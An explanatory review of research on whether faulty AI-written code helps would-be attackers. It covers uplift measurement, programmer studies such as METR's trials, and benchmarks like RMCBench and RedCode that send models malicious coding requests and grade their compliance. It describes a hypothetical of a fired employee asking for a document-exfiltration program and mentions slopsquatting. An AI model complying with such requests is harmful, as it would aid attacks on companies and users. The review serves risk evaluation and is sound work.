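# Whether Faulty AI-Written Code Helps People Who Want to Do Harm

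## What faulty code is and what uplift means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write computer programs on request, and some people ask for programs that do damage. The code they get is often faulty, meaning that it doesn't start, stops partway with an error, or runs to the end without doing what the person wanted. Whether faulty code still helps someone who means harm matters to the companies that decide which requests their models should refuse and to the researchers who grade how dangerous a model is, because both need a rule for answers that are partly right.

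One view is that code that doesn't work gives an attacker nothing, since a program that never runs cannot steal a file. Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, has come close to saying this. Scholes (2026) reported in *AI malware*, an article for the security company Expel, that Hutchins had tested models twice, once using all his experience and once acting as a beginner. As a beginner, he found that "you tend to get malware that just doesn't work." With his own expertise he worked a little faster, but he came across no technique he could not have found himself.

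The opposite view is that faulty code still helps, because the ideas in it matter more than the faults. A broken draft still gives an overall approach, an order of steps and the names of some tools, and a person can use those to finish the work. This view has some support from ordinary programming, where *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022) found that experienced programmers often value code that fails its tests. Early work on code models was consistent with both views. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, described Codex as poor at writing standalone malicious programs yet able to write parts for larger ones. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), a set of security tests from Meta, counted both code and guidance toward an attack as help.

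Hutchins and the programmers do not really contradict each other, because he was playing a person who, unlike the programmers, cannot repair a draft. Much of the dispute depends on who has the draft and what that person would have done without it, and some of it depends on what is wrong with the code.

### How code fails and what a reader can still learn from it

Functional correctness is whether code does what the person asked when it runs, which programmers usually check with tests. Executability is weaker, requiring only that the code builds and runs to the end without an error, even if it doesn't do what was asked. Conceptual content is what a reader can learn from code without running it, such as the order of steps, the tools and the overall approach. Code that won't build or that crashes can still have most of its conceptual content.

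A harmless example is a backup script that should find files changed since yesterday, copy them to a second disk, compare each copy with its original, and delete copies older than a month. It can fail in at least six ways.

| Fault | What happens | What a reader can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| The code does not parse (it breaks the grammar of the language) | An error appears before anything runs | Nearly everything: steps, tools, approach |
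| It crashes | It starts, then stops with an error | The plan, and how far it gets on this machine |
| It runs but does the wrong thing | No error appears; the script copies the wrong files | A plan that may itself be the mistake |
| It works only in another environment | It fails here and would run on a different system | The approach, though some steps may not carry over |
| It calls a library that does not exist | The installation or the import fails | That the step needs a tool, but not which one |
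| The key part is an empty placeholder | It may run to the end and skip the hard step | The steps around the gap |

Code that fails before it runs can be very close to working code. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 86,726 programs, written by seven models, that either crashed or failed to compile. Compiling turns source code into something a machine can run. In C++, 56.6 per cent of the compilation errors were missing imports, meaning that the program used a library but lacked the line that loads it. A reader can fix that with almost no effort. However, most of the seven models were small or old by 2026 standards. GPT-oss:120b, the newest and largest open model in the study, made this mistake once in C++, against 198 times for GPT-4.1-mini, so the share of faults that are this easy to fix probably shrinks as models improve.

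An early fault can also hide a later one. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024), for example, recorded wrong behaviour only in programs that had neither a syntax fault nor a crash. A backup script that does not parse may also have a bad plan, but nobody will find out until someone fixes the syntax.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) distinguishes code errors from code hallucinations, and whether a fault is "a detail" depends on which kind it is. In a code error, the tools exist and the task is possible, but the code contains a mistake, such as a loop that stops one item early. In a hallucination, the code relies on something that does not exist or cannot be true. The paper's test is whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it relies on. A debugger could fix the loop this way, but not a script built around an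 imaginary library, because the library would have to go. The view that the idea is what helps therefore fits errors fairly well but fits hallucinations badly, because in a hallucination the idea itself is false.

Hallucinations can also be hard to spot. Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Of the responses, 54 per cent were made-up code and 31 per cent were refusals. Two thirds of the made-up answers came with no warning, and 43 per cent of them would compile and run, with the falsehood only in a comment, a name or the explanation around the code. Because the requests were impossible by design, these rates do not carry over to everyday requests, but they do bear on how far a reader can trust the conceptual content of code that looks finished. Dasu and colleagues rank a hallucination as more severe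 when it is harder to detect and harder to fix. By that measure, a confident false answer that runs is more severe than one that is obviously broken.

When a prompt named a non-existent JavaScript or Rust package, even the largest models in that study wrote code for it 85 per cent of the time. Criminals can also register such names and wait for someone to install the packages, a trick called slopsquatting. A would-be attacker who follows a faulty draft may therefore install another attacker's program too.

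The value of code that breaks off in the middle or contains placeholders is harder to judge. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025) classes missing blocks of code as syntax faults because the result will not run, but for a reader a missing block is quite different from a missing bracket. If the backup script has an empty function where it should compare the copies, the other steps are still legible. A person who knows how to compare files then has most of what they need, while a person who doesn't has only an outline. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that the work remaining in an attack matters, not only the number of steps. Completing five steps out of six may be only a tenth of the work.

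Environment faults often go unnoticed until someone runs the code where it has to work. TechRadar's *Experts tried to get AI to create malicious security threats* described tests by the security company Netskope in which models produced malicious code that did not run consistently under realistic conditions. The same code might well have run in a simple test environment, so testers using different environments can reach different conclusions about whether it works.

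### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is the gain in a person's success or speed with a model, compared with what that person would manage without it. The comparison condition is the baseline, usually the same person with internet search but no model. Both forms of uplift are differences:

uplift in success = chance of success with the model − chance of success at the baseline

uplift in time = time needed at the baseline − time needed with the model

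Positive uplift means that the model helped. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested for uplift in a trial of whether novices do better on biology tasks with a model than with internet resources only. Marginal risk is an older, related idea. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) used the term for the risk that a new model adds to that from existing technology.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting definitions of "uplift". The research organisation RAND has used the term for any rise in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute for what bad actors could do with AI, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, for changes from one model version to the next. The same paper notes that "uplift" implies improvement, whereas the effect of a treatment can be positive, null or negative. Paskov,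 Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term a misnomer because some studies find no gain. Negative uplift means that the model's help leaves a person slower or less successful than the baseline.

Some researchers measure uplift as a ratio instead of a difference. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose U = HAI/H, the performance of the person with AI divided by the performance of the person alone. A ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it hides the size of the change. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent and a rise from 10 to 50 per cent both give U = 5, although the differences are 4 and 40 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues also want the AI to be tested alone, to separate real collaboration from a person passing on finished output. This comparison is useful for faulty code, because a draft that fails when the AI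 works alone may succeed once a person has repaired it.

For the same person and the same model, uplift can be large or small depending on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person with a model has a 40 per cent chance of producing a working backup script. If they would have had a 5 per cent chance with only the manual, uplift is 35 points. If they would have had a 30 per cent chance with internet search, uplift is 10 points. If the search engine also showed an AI summary at the top of the page, and they would have had a 38 per cent chance with that, uplift is 2 points.

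That last case is difficult for experimenters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines increasingly have AI built in, so a group with "internet only" may get some AI help anyway. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and heard similar concerns. One noted that programmers had automatic completion in their editors before they had Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, so any gain from Copilot is a gain over automatic completion. Paskov and colleagues use "control" for the comparison group inside a study and "baseline" for the reference point that readers use across studies. They warn that if researchers keep updating the baseline to include last year's models, each new model can show a small uplift while the total gain since before AI grows large.

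Uplift can also change as a person gains experience with AI. Another interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Attackers may have alternatives to writing code. Hutchins pointed out, in the interview Scholes wrote up, that malware that rewrites itself has long been for sale on underground markets. For someone able to buy it, the baseline is a working product, which is better than a faulty draft. Linder and colleagues note that technically simple help may add little to what a search already offers.

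An attacker can gain more than a higher chance of success per attempt. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) starts from a baseline with negligible or no use of AI and separates efficacy uplift (a higher probability that an attack succeeds) from volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims). Its models multiply the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. If faulty code leaves the chance of success at 1 per cent but leads ten times as many people to try, efficacy uplift is zero, yet the expected number of successful attacks rises tenfold.

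### What a faulty draft costs to use

A draft is only cheap to receive. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), a study of programmers working with Copilot, treated checking and editing its suggestions as new costs and used time to measure them. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) turned this into a rule: an assistant should hold back a suggestion when verifying and editing it would take longer than writing the code oneself. For a faulty draft the rule becomes

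R + C < S

where R is the time to read the draft, S is the time to do the job without it, and C is the repair cost, the time (and, behind it, the skill) needed to find and correct the faults. Finding includes noticing that there is a fault at all. A backup script that silently copies nothing can look fine for months.

This works for people who are sure to finish either way. Many are not. Let p be the chance that the repair succeeds, and let C be what the person spends on it whether it succeeds or not. After a failed repair the person starts again, but perhaps not from nothing, because the draft's plan may save some time k on the second try. The expected time with the draft is then R + C + (1 − p)(S − k), and the draft saves time if

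R + C < pS + (1 − p)k

The two views of faulty code are claims about p and k. If a beginner can hardly ever repair the draft and learns nothing usable from it, both are near zero, so the right-hand side is too, and reading the draft wastes time. Hutchins reported roughly this from a beginner's perspective. If the plan is very useful, the draft can be worth reading even when p is zero and the person discards all the code. But k can also be negative, because a plan built on a nonexistent library may lead someone to search for it and then for a substitute.

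The kind of fault affects C and p a good deal. Nogueira and colleagues gave models the error messages from their own faulty code and let them try again up to twice. For six of ten kinds of compilation error, between 12.4 and 15.4 per cent of cases ended in a program that passed all its tests. The figure was 5.3 per cent for undeclared variables and 7.8 per cent for mismatched types. They explain that a missing import takes one line in one place to fix, while fixing an undeclared variable requires understanding how the rest of the program uses it. People will have different rates from models, but the reason for the gap should apply to them too.

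Three people ask a model for the backup script and receive the same faulty draft. The numbers are invented, and the times apply only to those who finish.

| Person | At the baseline | With the faulty draft | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled programmer | 98% succeed, in 5 hours | 98% succeed, in 1 hour | 0 points; 4 hours saved |
| Novice who would not have started | 0% succeed | 30% succeed, in 10 hours | +30 points; no time to compare |
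| Novice who had a tutorial that works | 80% succeed, in 3 hours | 30% succeed, in 10 hours | −50 points; 7 hours lost |

The programmer reads the code for 20 minutes and spends 40 minutes finding and repairing the fault, so the job takes one hour instead of five. A study that counted only successes would miss the four hours saved and record no uplift. The novice who would never have started without the model saves no time and spends ten hours on the task, but in this case the model has made something new possible. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, U, which is infinite when the baseline is zero. They treat an infinite U as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But U would be infinite whether the draft helped 30 per cent of such novices succeed or only one in a thousand, so the difference in success rates is still worth reporting alongside it.

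Two novices have the same skill and do equally well with the same faulty draft. One of them had a working tutorial open but left it for the draft, which looked tailor-made. For that novice the draft produced negative uplift, which no one could detect by examining the draft alone.

Records of real work hint that uplift can be positive or negative. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding sessions with AI agents, found that users kept 59.4 per cent of the code the agents produced. Sessions in which person and agent worked together took a median of 5.5 minutes per 100 lines kept, against 7.6 minutes for people writing alone and 10.7 for "vibe coding", where the person leaves the writing to the agent. The tasks may have differed between these groups, and the timings left out any work outside the session. In security, SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026)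 reported that in a hacking competition where 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not, the experienced groups gained considerably and the less-skilled ones had weaker outcomes. Other differences between the teams with agents and those without may account for part of this.

### Malicious users and frustrated users

A malicious user intends to do harm but may have any level of skill. Murray and colleagues use a scale that runs from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of capable state institutions. People near the top can write their own code or buy it, so a faulty draft saves them some hours at best, much as it does the programmer with the backup script. Those hours may still matter to someone who runs many operations.

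"Frustrated user" has two senses, and arguments about faulty code often switch between them. It can mean a person with a grievance and no hacking background, such as an employee who has just lost a job and wants to hurt the company. This person is a malicious novice. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that opportunistic attackers with little experience tend to take up tools that demand little expertise. A draft that needs repair suits them poorly, because the people who know least have the most trouble repairing it. However, their baseline is close to zero, so nearly all of what they achieve with the draft is uplift.

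In its other sense, the phrase describes a person worn down by code that keeps failing. Most such people are ordinary programmers with no bad intentions, but an aggrieved novice who asks for malicious code is likely to reach that point quite soon. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each round of repair has a 10 per cent chance of producing working code. Someone who gives up after three rounds succeeds 27 per cent of the time, and someone who continues for twenty succeeds 88 per cent of the time. Real rounds are not independent like this, because a fault that a person does not understand often remains after further rounds, but patience can still matter as much as the quality of the first draft.

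A model can make a person more or less patient. Repeated failure drives some people away, and the view that broken code is harmless relies on this more than its defenders usually admit. But a draft that almost works can keep someone going who would have stopped at a blank page. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) suspect that motivation is part of what they call onboarding uplift, which is help in getting started on an unfamiliar task rather than in carrying it out. The person's patience matters much less once an agent, a model that can run commands, read the results and try again by itself, takes over the repairs. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that by April 2026 AI had made offensive capabilities much more widely available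 to people without special expertise.

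## Studies of programmers given faulty code

Ordinary programming is the easiest setting in which to study how useful faulty code is, because researchers can show programmers the code and ask what they think of it, or watch them work with it. Programmers mostly say that flawed code helps them. Measurements of their work are more mixed, and in one well-known trial experienced developers took longer but believed they had saved time.

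### What programmers say failing code is worth

Dibia and colleagues recruited 49 programmers at a large technology company and asked each to judge 12 short programs that a model had written. Participants needed at least a year or two of experience with Python, but could qualify even if they used it only a few times a year. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems with tests and hand-written solutions. Five models, all weak by 2026 standards, wrote the code: two sizes of CodeGen, which is publicly available, and three versions of Codex.

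Each participant saw the task, its tests, the model's code and the correct solution, without being told which piece of code was which. They judged whether the two pieces did the same thing. They then learned which one the model had written and rated, on five-point scales, how useful it would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to correct.

The researchers dropped three participants who had answered unusually fast and no better than chance, which left 46 people and 552 ratings of 290 programs. Of these programs, 213 failed their tests, and participants rated 90 of the failures (42 per cent) at least "somewhat useful". They gave at least that rating to 75 of the 77 programs that passed (97 per cent).

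Programmers tended to rate code as more valuable when they thought it was easier to fix. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.87 between value and perceived accuracy. In the paper's example, a function for counting even and odd numbers failed its tests, but programmers found it useful because adding a short absolute-value check fixed it. The same person gave all the ratings for a program one after another, which may have raised both correlations. Even so, programmers seem to have liked failing code mainly when it looked easy to fix.

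### Edit similarity and the combined metric

Benchmarks for code usually score each program as a pass or a fail, so a draft with one wrong character gets the same mark as a page of nonsense. Dibia and colleagues looked for a score that gave some credit for being close. One candidate was edit similarity:

edit similarity = 1 − lev(gen, ref) / max(len(gen), len(ref))

Here gen is the model's code, ref is the correct solution and len is the length in characters. The term lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Identical texts score 1. The combined metric adds the test result, PASS, which is 1 for code that passes and 0 for code that fails:

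combined = min(1, PASS + edit similarity)

Code that passes gets full marks however differently it is written, and code that fails gets its edit similarity.

Suppose the backup script should delete copies older than 30 days, and the correct solution checks for `age > 30`. One model writes `age < 30`, which has one wrong character out of eight. This code has an edit similarity of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, and its combined score is the same because it fails its tests. Another model writes `30 < age`, which means the same as the correct solution but is seven edits away from it. This code has an edit similarity of only 0.125, but its combined score is 1 because it passes its tests.

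The combined metric correlated with rated value at 0.70, compared with 0.61 for the tests alone and 0.48 for edit similarity alone. The programmers' own effort ratings correlated with value much more strongly, at 0.94. Dibia and colleagues had chosen edit similarity as a stand-in for effort and were surprised that it matched the effort ratings less well than the test results did.

The backup script illustrates one possible reason. The version that scores 0.875 deletes all the recent copies and keeps the old ones. Anyone can fix it with one keystroke once they notice the fault, but a count of characters doesn't include the effort of noticing it. Edit similarity also requires a correct solution to compare with, which someone writing a new program doesn't have.

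### Why 42 per cent is not a general rate

Dibia and colleagues deliberately chose many problems on which the tests and edit similarity disagreed. They aimed for 60 problems: 20 where the largest model's code failed its tests but looked much like the solution, 20 where it passed but looked different, and 20 where the two measures agreed. Before this selection, the measures disagreed in only about 30 per cent of cases. Failing code that looked unlike the solution mostly got low ratings, so a random sample would probably have given a figure below 42 per cent.

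Participants also had the correct solution. Comparing a faulty function with a working one makes the fault much easier to find, and finding it may be the step a weaker programmer cannot manage. In terms of the effort model, having the solution removed much of the repair effort before participants estimated it.

The professionals in the study predicted how much work a repair would be, but did not repair any code. The problems were small and self-contained, and 59 per cent of the participants had never used an AI programming assistant. Their ratings are good evidence that experienced people see something worth keeping in code that fails, but much weaker evidence about how long the repair would take or whether a less experienced person would finish it.

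### Interviews about flawed translations

Software engineers had expressed similar views in earlier interviews. For *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), Weisz, Muller and colleagues spoke to 11 engineers at IBM about TransCoder, a model that translates code from one programming language to another. TransCoder's top answer was correct only 35 per cent of the time when translating from Java to Python. The engineers tried a prototype that showed a real translation with a logic error in one of its loops.

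Many of the programmers wanted the tool despite its faults. One said he would rather do the work himself if the output was "egregiously wrong", but would otherwise accept "a head start of any sort". Another was less patient with small faults unrelated to the main problem, because repeatedly stopping to fix them would interrupt his work.

The engineers tolerated errors because they did not have to trust the translation. They expected to test and review it as they would a colleague's code. Two of them spotted the logic error using a feature that showed alternative translations of doubtful lines. Someone with a single draft, no tests and no reviewer has less reason to tolerate errors.

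### An experiment with imperfect drafts

Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022), in *Better Together?*, then measured whether such drafts improved people's work. They asked 32 IBM employees who write code in their jobs to translate two data structures (ways of organising data in a program) from Java to Python. Each person translated one with TransCoder's output and the other without it. The researchers set a 30-minute limit for each translation, deliberately too short for people to finish. They gave some people one draft and others five, and varied the quality of the drafts.

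The researchers measured errors per line and the share of methods (named blocks of code that each do a specific task) that passed their tests without changes.

| Who produced the code | Errors per line | Working methods |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.63 | 31.4% |
| TransCoder alone | 0.37 | 47.1% |
| People with TransCoder's drafts | 0.31 | 50.9% |

More than half of the methods in the drafts were faulty, but people with drafts still made about half as many errors per line as people without them. This is direct evidence that faulty code can help. Most of the gain was already in the drafts, which were better than what people wrote alone in half an hour. The middle row shows this by giving the AI-alone comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Without it, the gain would seem to come from people repairing the drafts.

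Overall, the 32 participants made no net improvement in the share of working methods. Seventeen ended with a lower error rate than the best draft they had received, but nine ended with a higher rate than the worst one. Many never ran their code, although they were free to do so and it would have exposed many of the errors.

Recent practice was the only factor that clearly predicted who improved a draft. The odds of an improvement were 15.3 times as high for people who had used Python in the past month as for people who had used it only within the past year. All of them had been familiar with both languages for more than a year, so this large difference suggests that repair depends on quite specific skills. The estimate comes from only 32 people, though, so its exact size is very uncertain.

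Better drafts led to fewer errors, with 0.22 per line compared with 0.40 for people who received worse ones. People given five draft translations made about as many errors as people given one, but reported more frustration and mental effort. Asking a model for several versions of a program may therefore be a poor substitute for being able to tell which version works.

The drafts also changed the kinds of mistakes that remained. Missing code fell from 10.2 to 2.2 per cent of all errors, while wrongly translated statements rose from 11.8 to 36.8 per cent. One participant noted that TransCoder sometimes turned "size - 1" into "size", a change that an untrained reader could easily miss. Because such a draft looks complete, it is useful as an outline, but its faults are harder to see.

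About 69 per cent of participants said the translations had taught them something about Python, such as a function they didn't know or syntax they had forgotten. This is conceptual content in the sense used earlier, and people got it from code that was often wrong. One engineer liked working with the draft but doubted that it had helped him understand the program.

Two participants gave up early when they had to work without a draft from TransCoder. One had written nothing after 17 minutes and the other had five lines after 13. With a draft, both made good progress and even improved on it. They resemble the novice in the earlier example who would not have started without a model, and their results suggest that a faulty draft can provide onboarding uplift. But they were capable engineers with weak Python, who could read an unfamiliar program and work out how to check it. A person who has never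 programmed would lack both Python and those skills.

### Copilot as an asset or a liability

Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues (2022), in *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer*, concluded that Copilot can be an asset for experts and a liability for novices. This is close to what the effort model predicts, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers examined code and did not observe experts or novices using it.

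"GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer: Asset or Liability?" compared Copilot's answers to five assignments from a Python course, 50 for each assignment, with students' submissions. Copilot's answers were correct 35 per cent of the time and the students' 59 per cent. An automatic repair tool called Refactory then fixed 95 per cent of Copilot's faulty programs, in an average of 4.94 seconds, and 89 per cent of the students', in an average of 6.48 seconds. Some of Copilot's faults were tiny, such as a "greater than" sign where the task needed "greater than or equal to".

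Despite the averages, Refactory repaired a larger share of the students' programs on two of the five assignments. A more serious problem is that Refactory works by matching a faulty program to a known correct solution and changing the parts that differ. The participants in Dibia and colleagues' study also had the answer from the start.

One assignment asked for three separate functions. All 50 of Copilot's answers failed because they used a single function, yet Refactory, which had a correct solution to work from, could repair 92 per cent of them. A person without a correct solution would first have to realise that the code solved the wrong problem.

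Moradi Dakhel and colleagues argue that novices may accept faulty suggestions because they do not recognise the faults. This is plausible and consistent with the effect of recent Python practice in the IBM experiment. But the students in the comparison never saw Copilot's code, so their results cannot show how beginners would handle it.

The same paper describes an experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues in which 24 people worked on small Python tasks with Copilot. Copilot did not necessarily make them faster or more successful, but they preferred to use it because it gave them a good starting point. A later trial showed that how much people like a draft can be a poor guide to how much time it saves them.

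### METR's developer trials

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran this trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, in open-source projects (projects whose code anyone can read) that they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task, and search engines were always allowed. When they used AI, developers mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

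Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 per cent. Tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), so the uplift in time was negative.

Faulty output was one of the likely causes of the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the model's suggestions, and they often read, tested or edited code before rejecting it. One lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the changes and did the work by hand. Every developer reported having to modify AI-written code, and 56 per cent said they often had to make major changes. In the analysed recordings, developers spent about 9 per cent of their time on tasks with AI reviewing and cleaning up its output. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting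 for answers.

These developers had little need for a draft because they already knew their projects well. AI slowed them down more on familiar kinds of tasks, and they described it as more useful on unfamiliar work. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a version of a project) thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. The analysis by familiarity was exploratory and rested on few tasks, but its direction makes sense. Someone who could do the job quickly alone has less time to save, so checking a bad suggestion is more likely to leave them slower overall.

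The 19 per cent figure describes tools from early 2025 and is already out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a further trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original trial were 18 per cent faster with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. The 47 new developers were 4 per cent faster, with an interval from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

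The real gain was probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join for that reason, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did join held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers lost track of their time while running several agents at once. METR thinks AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

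Surveys give much larger figures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of the added value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR distinguished speed from value because people may use AI for tasks that have become quick but were never very important.

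METR treats these answers with caution. The researchers looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could inspect the public output of two, and were confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The same doubt applies to the 42 per cent in Dibia and colleagues' study, which also rests on people's opinions about help they might receive.

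Some of the repair work also falls to people other than the one who used the model. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking developers' work. In those data, which cover 22,000 developers, individual gains persisted up to May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster than those gains. The figures come from a vendor and do not isolate the effect of AI, but they are a reason to be careful with any measure that covers only the time until the first programmer finishes.

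### From harmless tasks to malicious ones

Several conditions in these studies made faulty code easier to repair than it would be in a malicious project. The HumanEval problems came with tests, the IBM participants had working Java code beside them, and METR's developers usually had another person review their work. An attacker may be unable to inspect the computer on which the program has to work, and a lone attacker cannot easily ask a colleague why it fails.

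However, the slowdown METR measured may overstate how much AI-written code would slow down someone who needs a program to work only once. METR's developers worked on large, mature projects with strict rules about style, documentation and tests, and some of their cleaning up was needed only because of those rules. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but fell short on these other requirements. Someone who needs a program to work only once has no reason to care about its documentation, so a draft that these projects would reject may already be good enough.

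The METR result also applies less well to people doing unfamiliar work. A skilled attacker using well-practised methods is in roughly the same position as METR's developers. An aggrieved novice is doing unfamiliar work, where developers found AI most useful, but lacks the general programming skill that let them benefit from it. None of these experiments gave beginners faulty code and measured their repairs, so they don't show whether the novice's unfamiliarity with the work or lack of skill matters more. Trials in which novices attempt hacking tasks provide more direct evidence.

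All the tasks were harmless, so the models had no reason to refuse or to leave anything out. The results therefore show what a person can do with a draft after receiving one, but not how often a malicious request produces one.

Attackers probably misjudge how AI affects their speed, as the developers in METR's study did. Those developers' estimates were off by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just finished the work. An attacker who says that a model made a job faster could be just as wrong, and usually no one has timed the same job without the model.

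## Laboratory tests that grade malicious code

Unlike the programmer studies, tests of malicious code usually involve malicious requests and no programmer. Researchers send a model a list of requests and grade each answer, either by reading it or by running it in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no damage. The same answers can look alarming or useless depending on what the grader checks.

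### Six ways to grade one answer

Suppose an employee who has just lost their job asks a model for a program that secretly copies documents from the company's computers to a machine at home. The model writes roughly a page of code and explains each step. The program runs without an error message, but it copies nothing because it looks in a folder that those computers don't have. If someone fixed that, the program would then fail to send the documents, because it relies on an online service that the model made up.

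| What the grader checks | Verdict on this answer |
|---|---|
| Did the model comply? | Yes. It wrote what looks like the requested program |
| Does a judge expect the answer to help? | Probably yes. The steps are in a sensible order and the explanation is clear |
| Does the code parse? | Yes |
| Does the code run? | Yes. It ends without an error |
| Does the code achieve the effect? | No. It copies nothing |
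| How many faults stand between the code and success? | Two, or one if the grader stops at the first |

Each of the first five checks is harder to pass than the one before. The last has no pass mark, but it comes closest to measuring how much work a repair would take, because it concerns how far failing code is from working.

A benchmark that used any of the first four checks would count this answer as a success for the attacker. One that tested the effect would score it zero, the same as a refusal or nonsense. An answer that fails an early check is also not always worse than one that fails later. A missing bracket would make the program fail the third check, but it is much easier to fix than a service that doesn't exist.

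### Compliance

*RMCBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used the loosest of these checks and is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers sent its 473 requests, covering 11 kinds of malicious code, to 11 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. GPT-4 then labelled each of the 5,203 answers "good" if the model refused, "bad" if the answer was relevant and harmful, or "unclear" if it was meaningless, incomplete or off the point. On average, the models refused 28.71 per cent of the requests.

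Chen and colleagues did not check whether any of the code ran. A response was labeled "bad" if it gave written guidance on how to build the program, even without code. The refusal rate therefore measures how willing the models were to help, and gives very little information about how good their help was.

GPT-4 had the most trouble labelling faulty answers. Chen and colleagues checked 269 of its labels by hand and found that it recognised all 60 refusals and 168 of 171 harmful answers, but also labelled 27 of the 38 unclear answers "bad". Some of these unclear answers contained only part of a malicious program, and the researchers found such fragments usually meaningless and hard to read. In this sample, the researchers considered about one in seven of the answers that GPT-4 labelled "bad" to be unclear. People disagree about whether such fragments help an attacker, and checking whether a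 model complied cannot settle the question.

Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 collections of malicious requests published between 2023 and 2025, ranging in size from 100 to 12,662 requests. They concluded that refusal rates from different collections are not comparable, because the requests and labelling methods differ too much. None of the 13 came with Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of how far several raters agree beyond chance, or a similar measure. This probably matters little for plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, but more for half-working answers, where raters have more room to disagree.

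### A judge's opinion

In December 2023, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, another benchmark that is now outdated, set a somewhat stricter standard. An answer counted as helpful if it was directly related to the request and contributed significantly to completing it. Meta's researchers collected three answers from each model to each of 1,000 requests and searched them for refusals. One Llama model then described what each remaining answer could mean for an attack, and a second model used the answer and this description to decide whether the answer was malicious. By this measure, seven models helped with about half of the requests.

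The researchers inspected 465 answers by hand. They agreed with the automated method on 94 per cent of the answers it had flagged as helpful, and it had flagged 84 per cent of all the answers they judged helpful. The method therefore agreed well with human readers, but readers can be wrong about whether code works. The method may also have favoured faulty code, because the judge saw each answer next to another model's description of what the answer could lead to. Meta's researchers acknowledged that they had not tested whether the suggestions would combine into a complete attack.

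*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a more detailed scale. Its RedCode-Gen section has 160 requests for malicious programs in eight categories. GPT-4 graded each response, giving 0 for a refusal, 1 for irrelevant code, 2 for incomplete code, 3 or 4 for complete but insufficient code, and 5 for complete and sufficient code. The researchers also used a compiler and sent the code to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products.

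GPT-4o scored 69.4 per cent with the judge, but the scanners flagged only 3.8 per cent of its answers. Antivirus products don't test whether a program works. They look largely for signs of known malware, so they can miss a new program that works and flag a broken copy of an old one. The low scanner figure is therefore little evidence of how well the code worked, or that the judge's scores were far too high. Guo and colleagues took it as a sign that malware written by models was much less malicious than malware written by people, but an attacker would prefer a program that no scanner flags. The results are also not recent, as they date from 2024.

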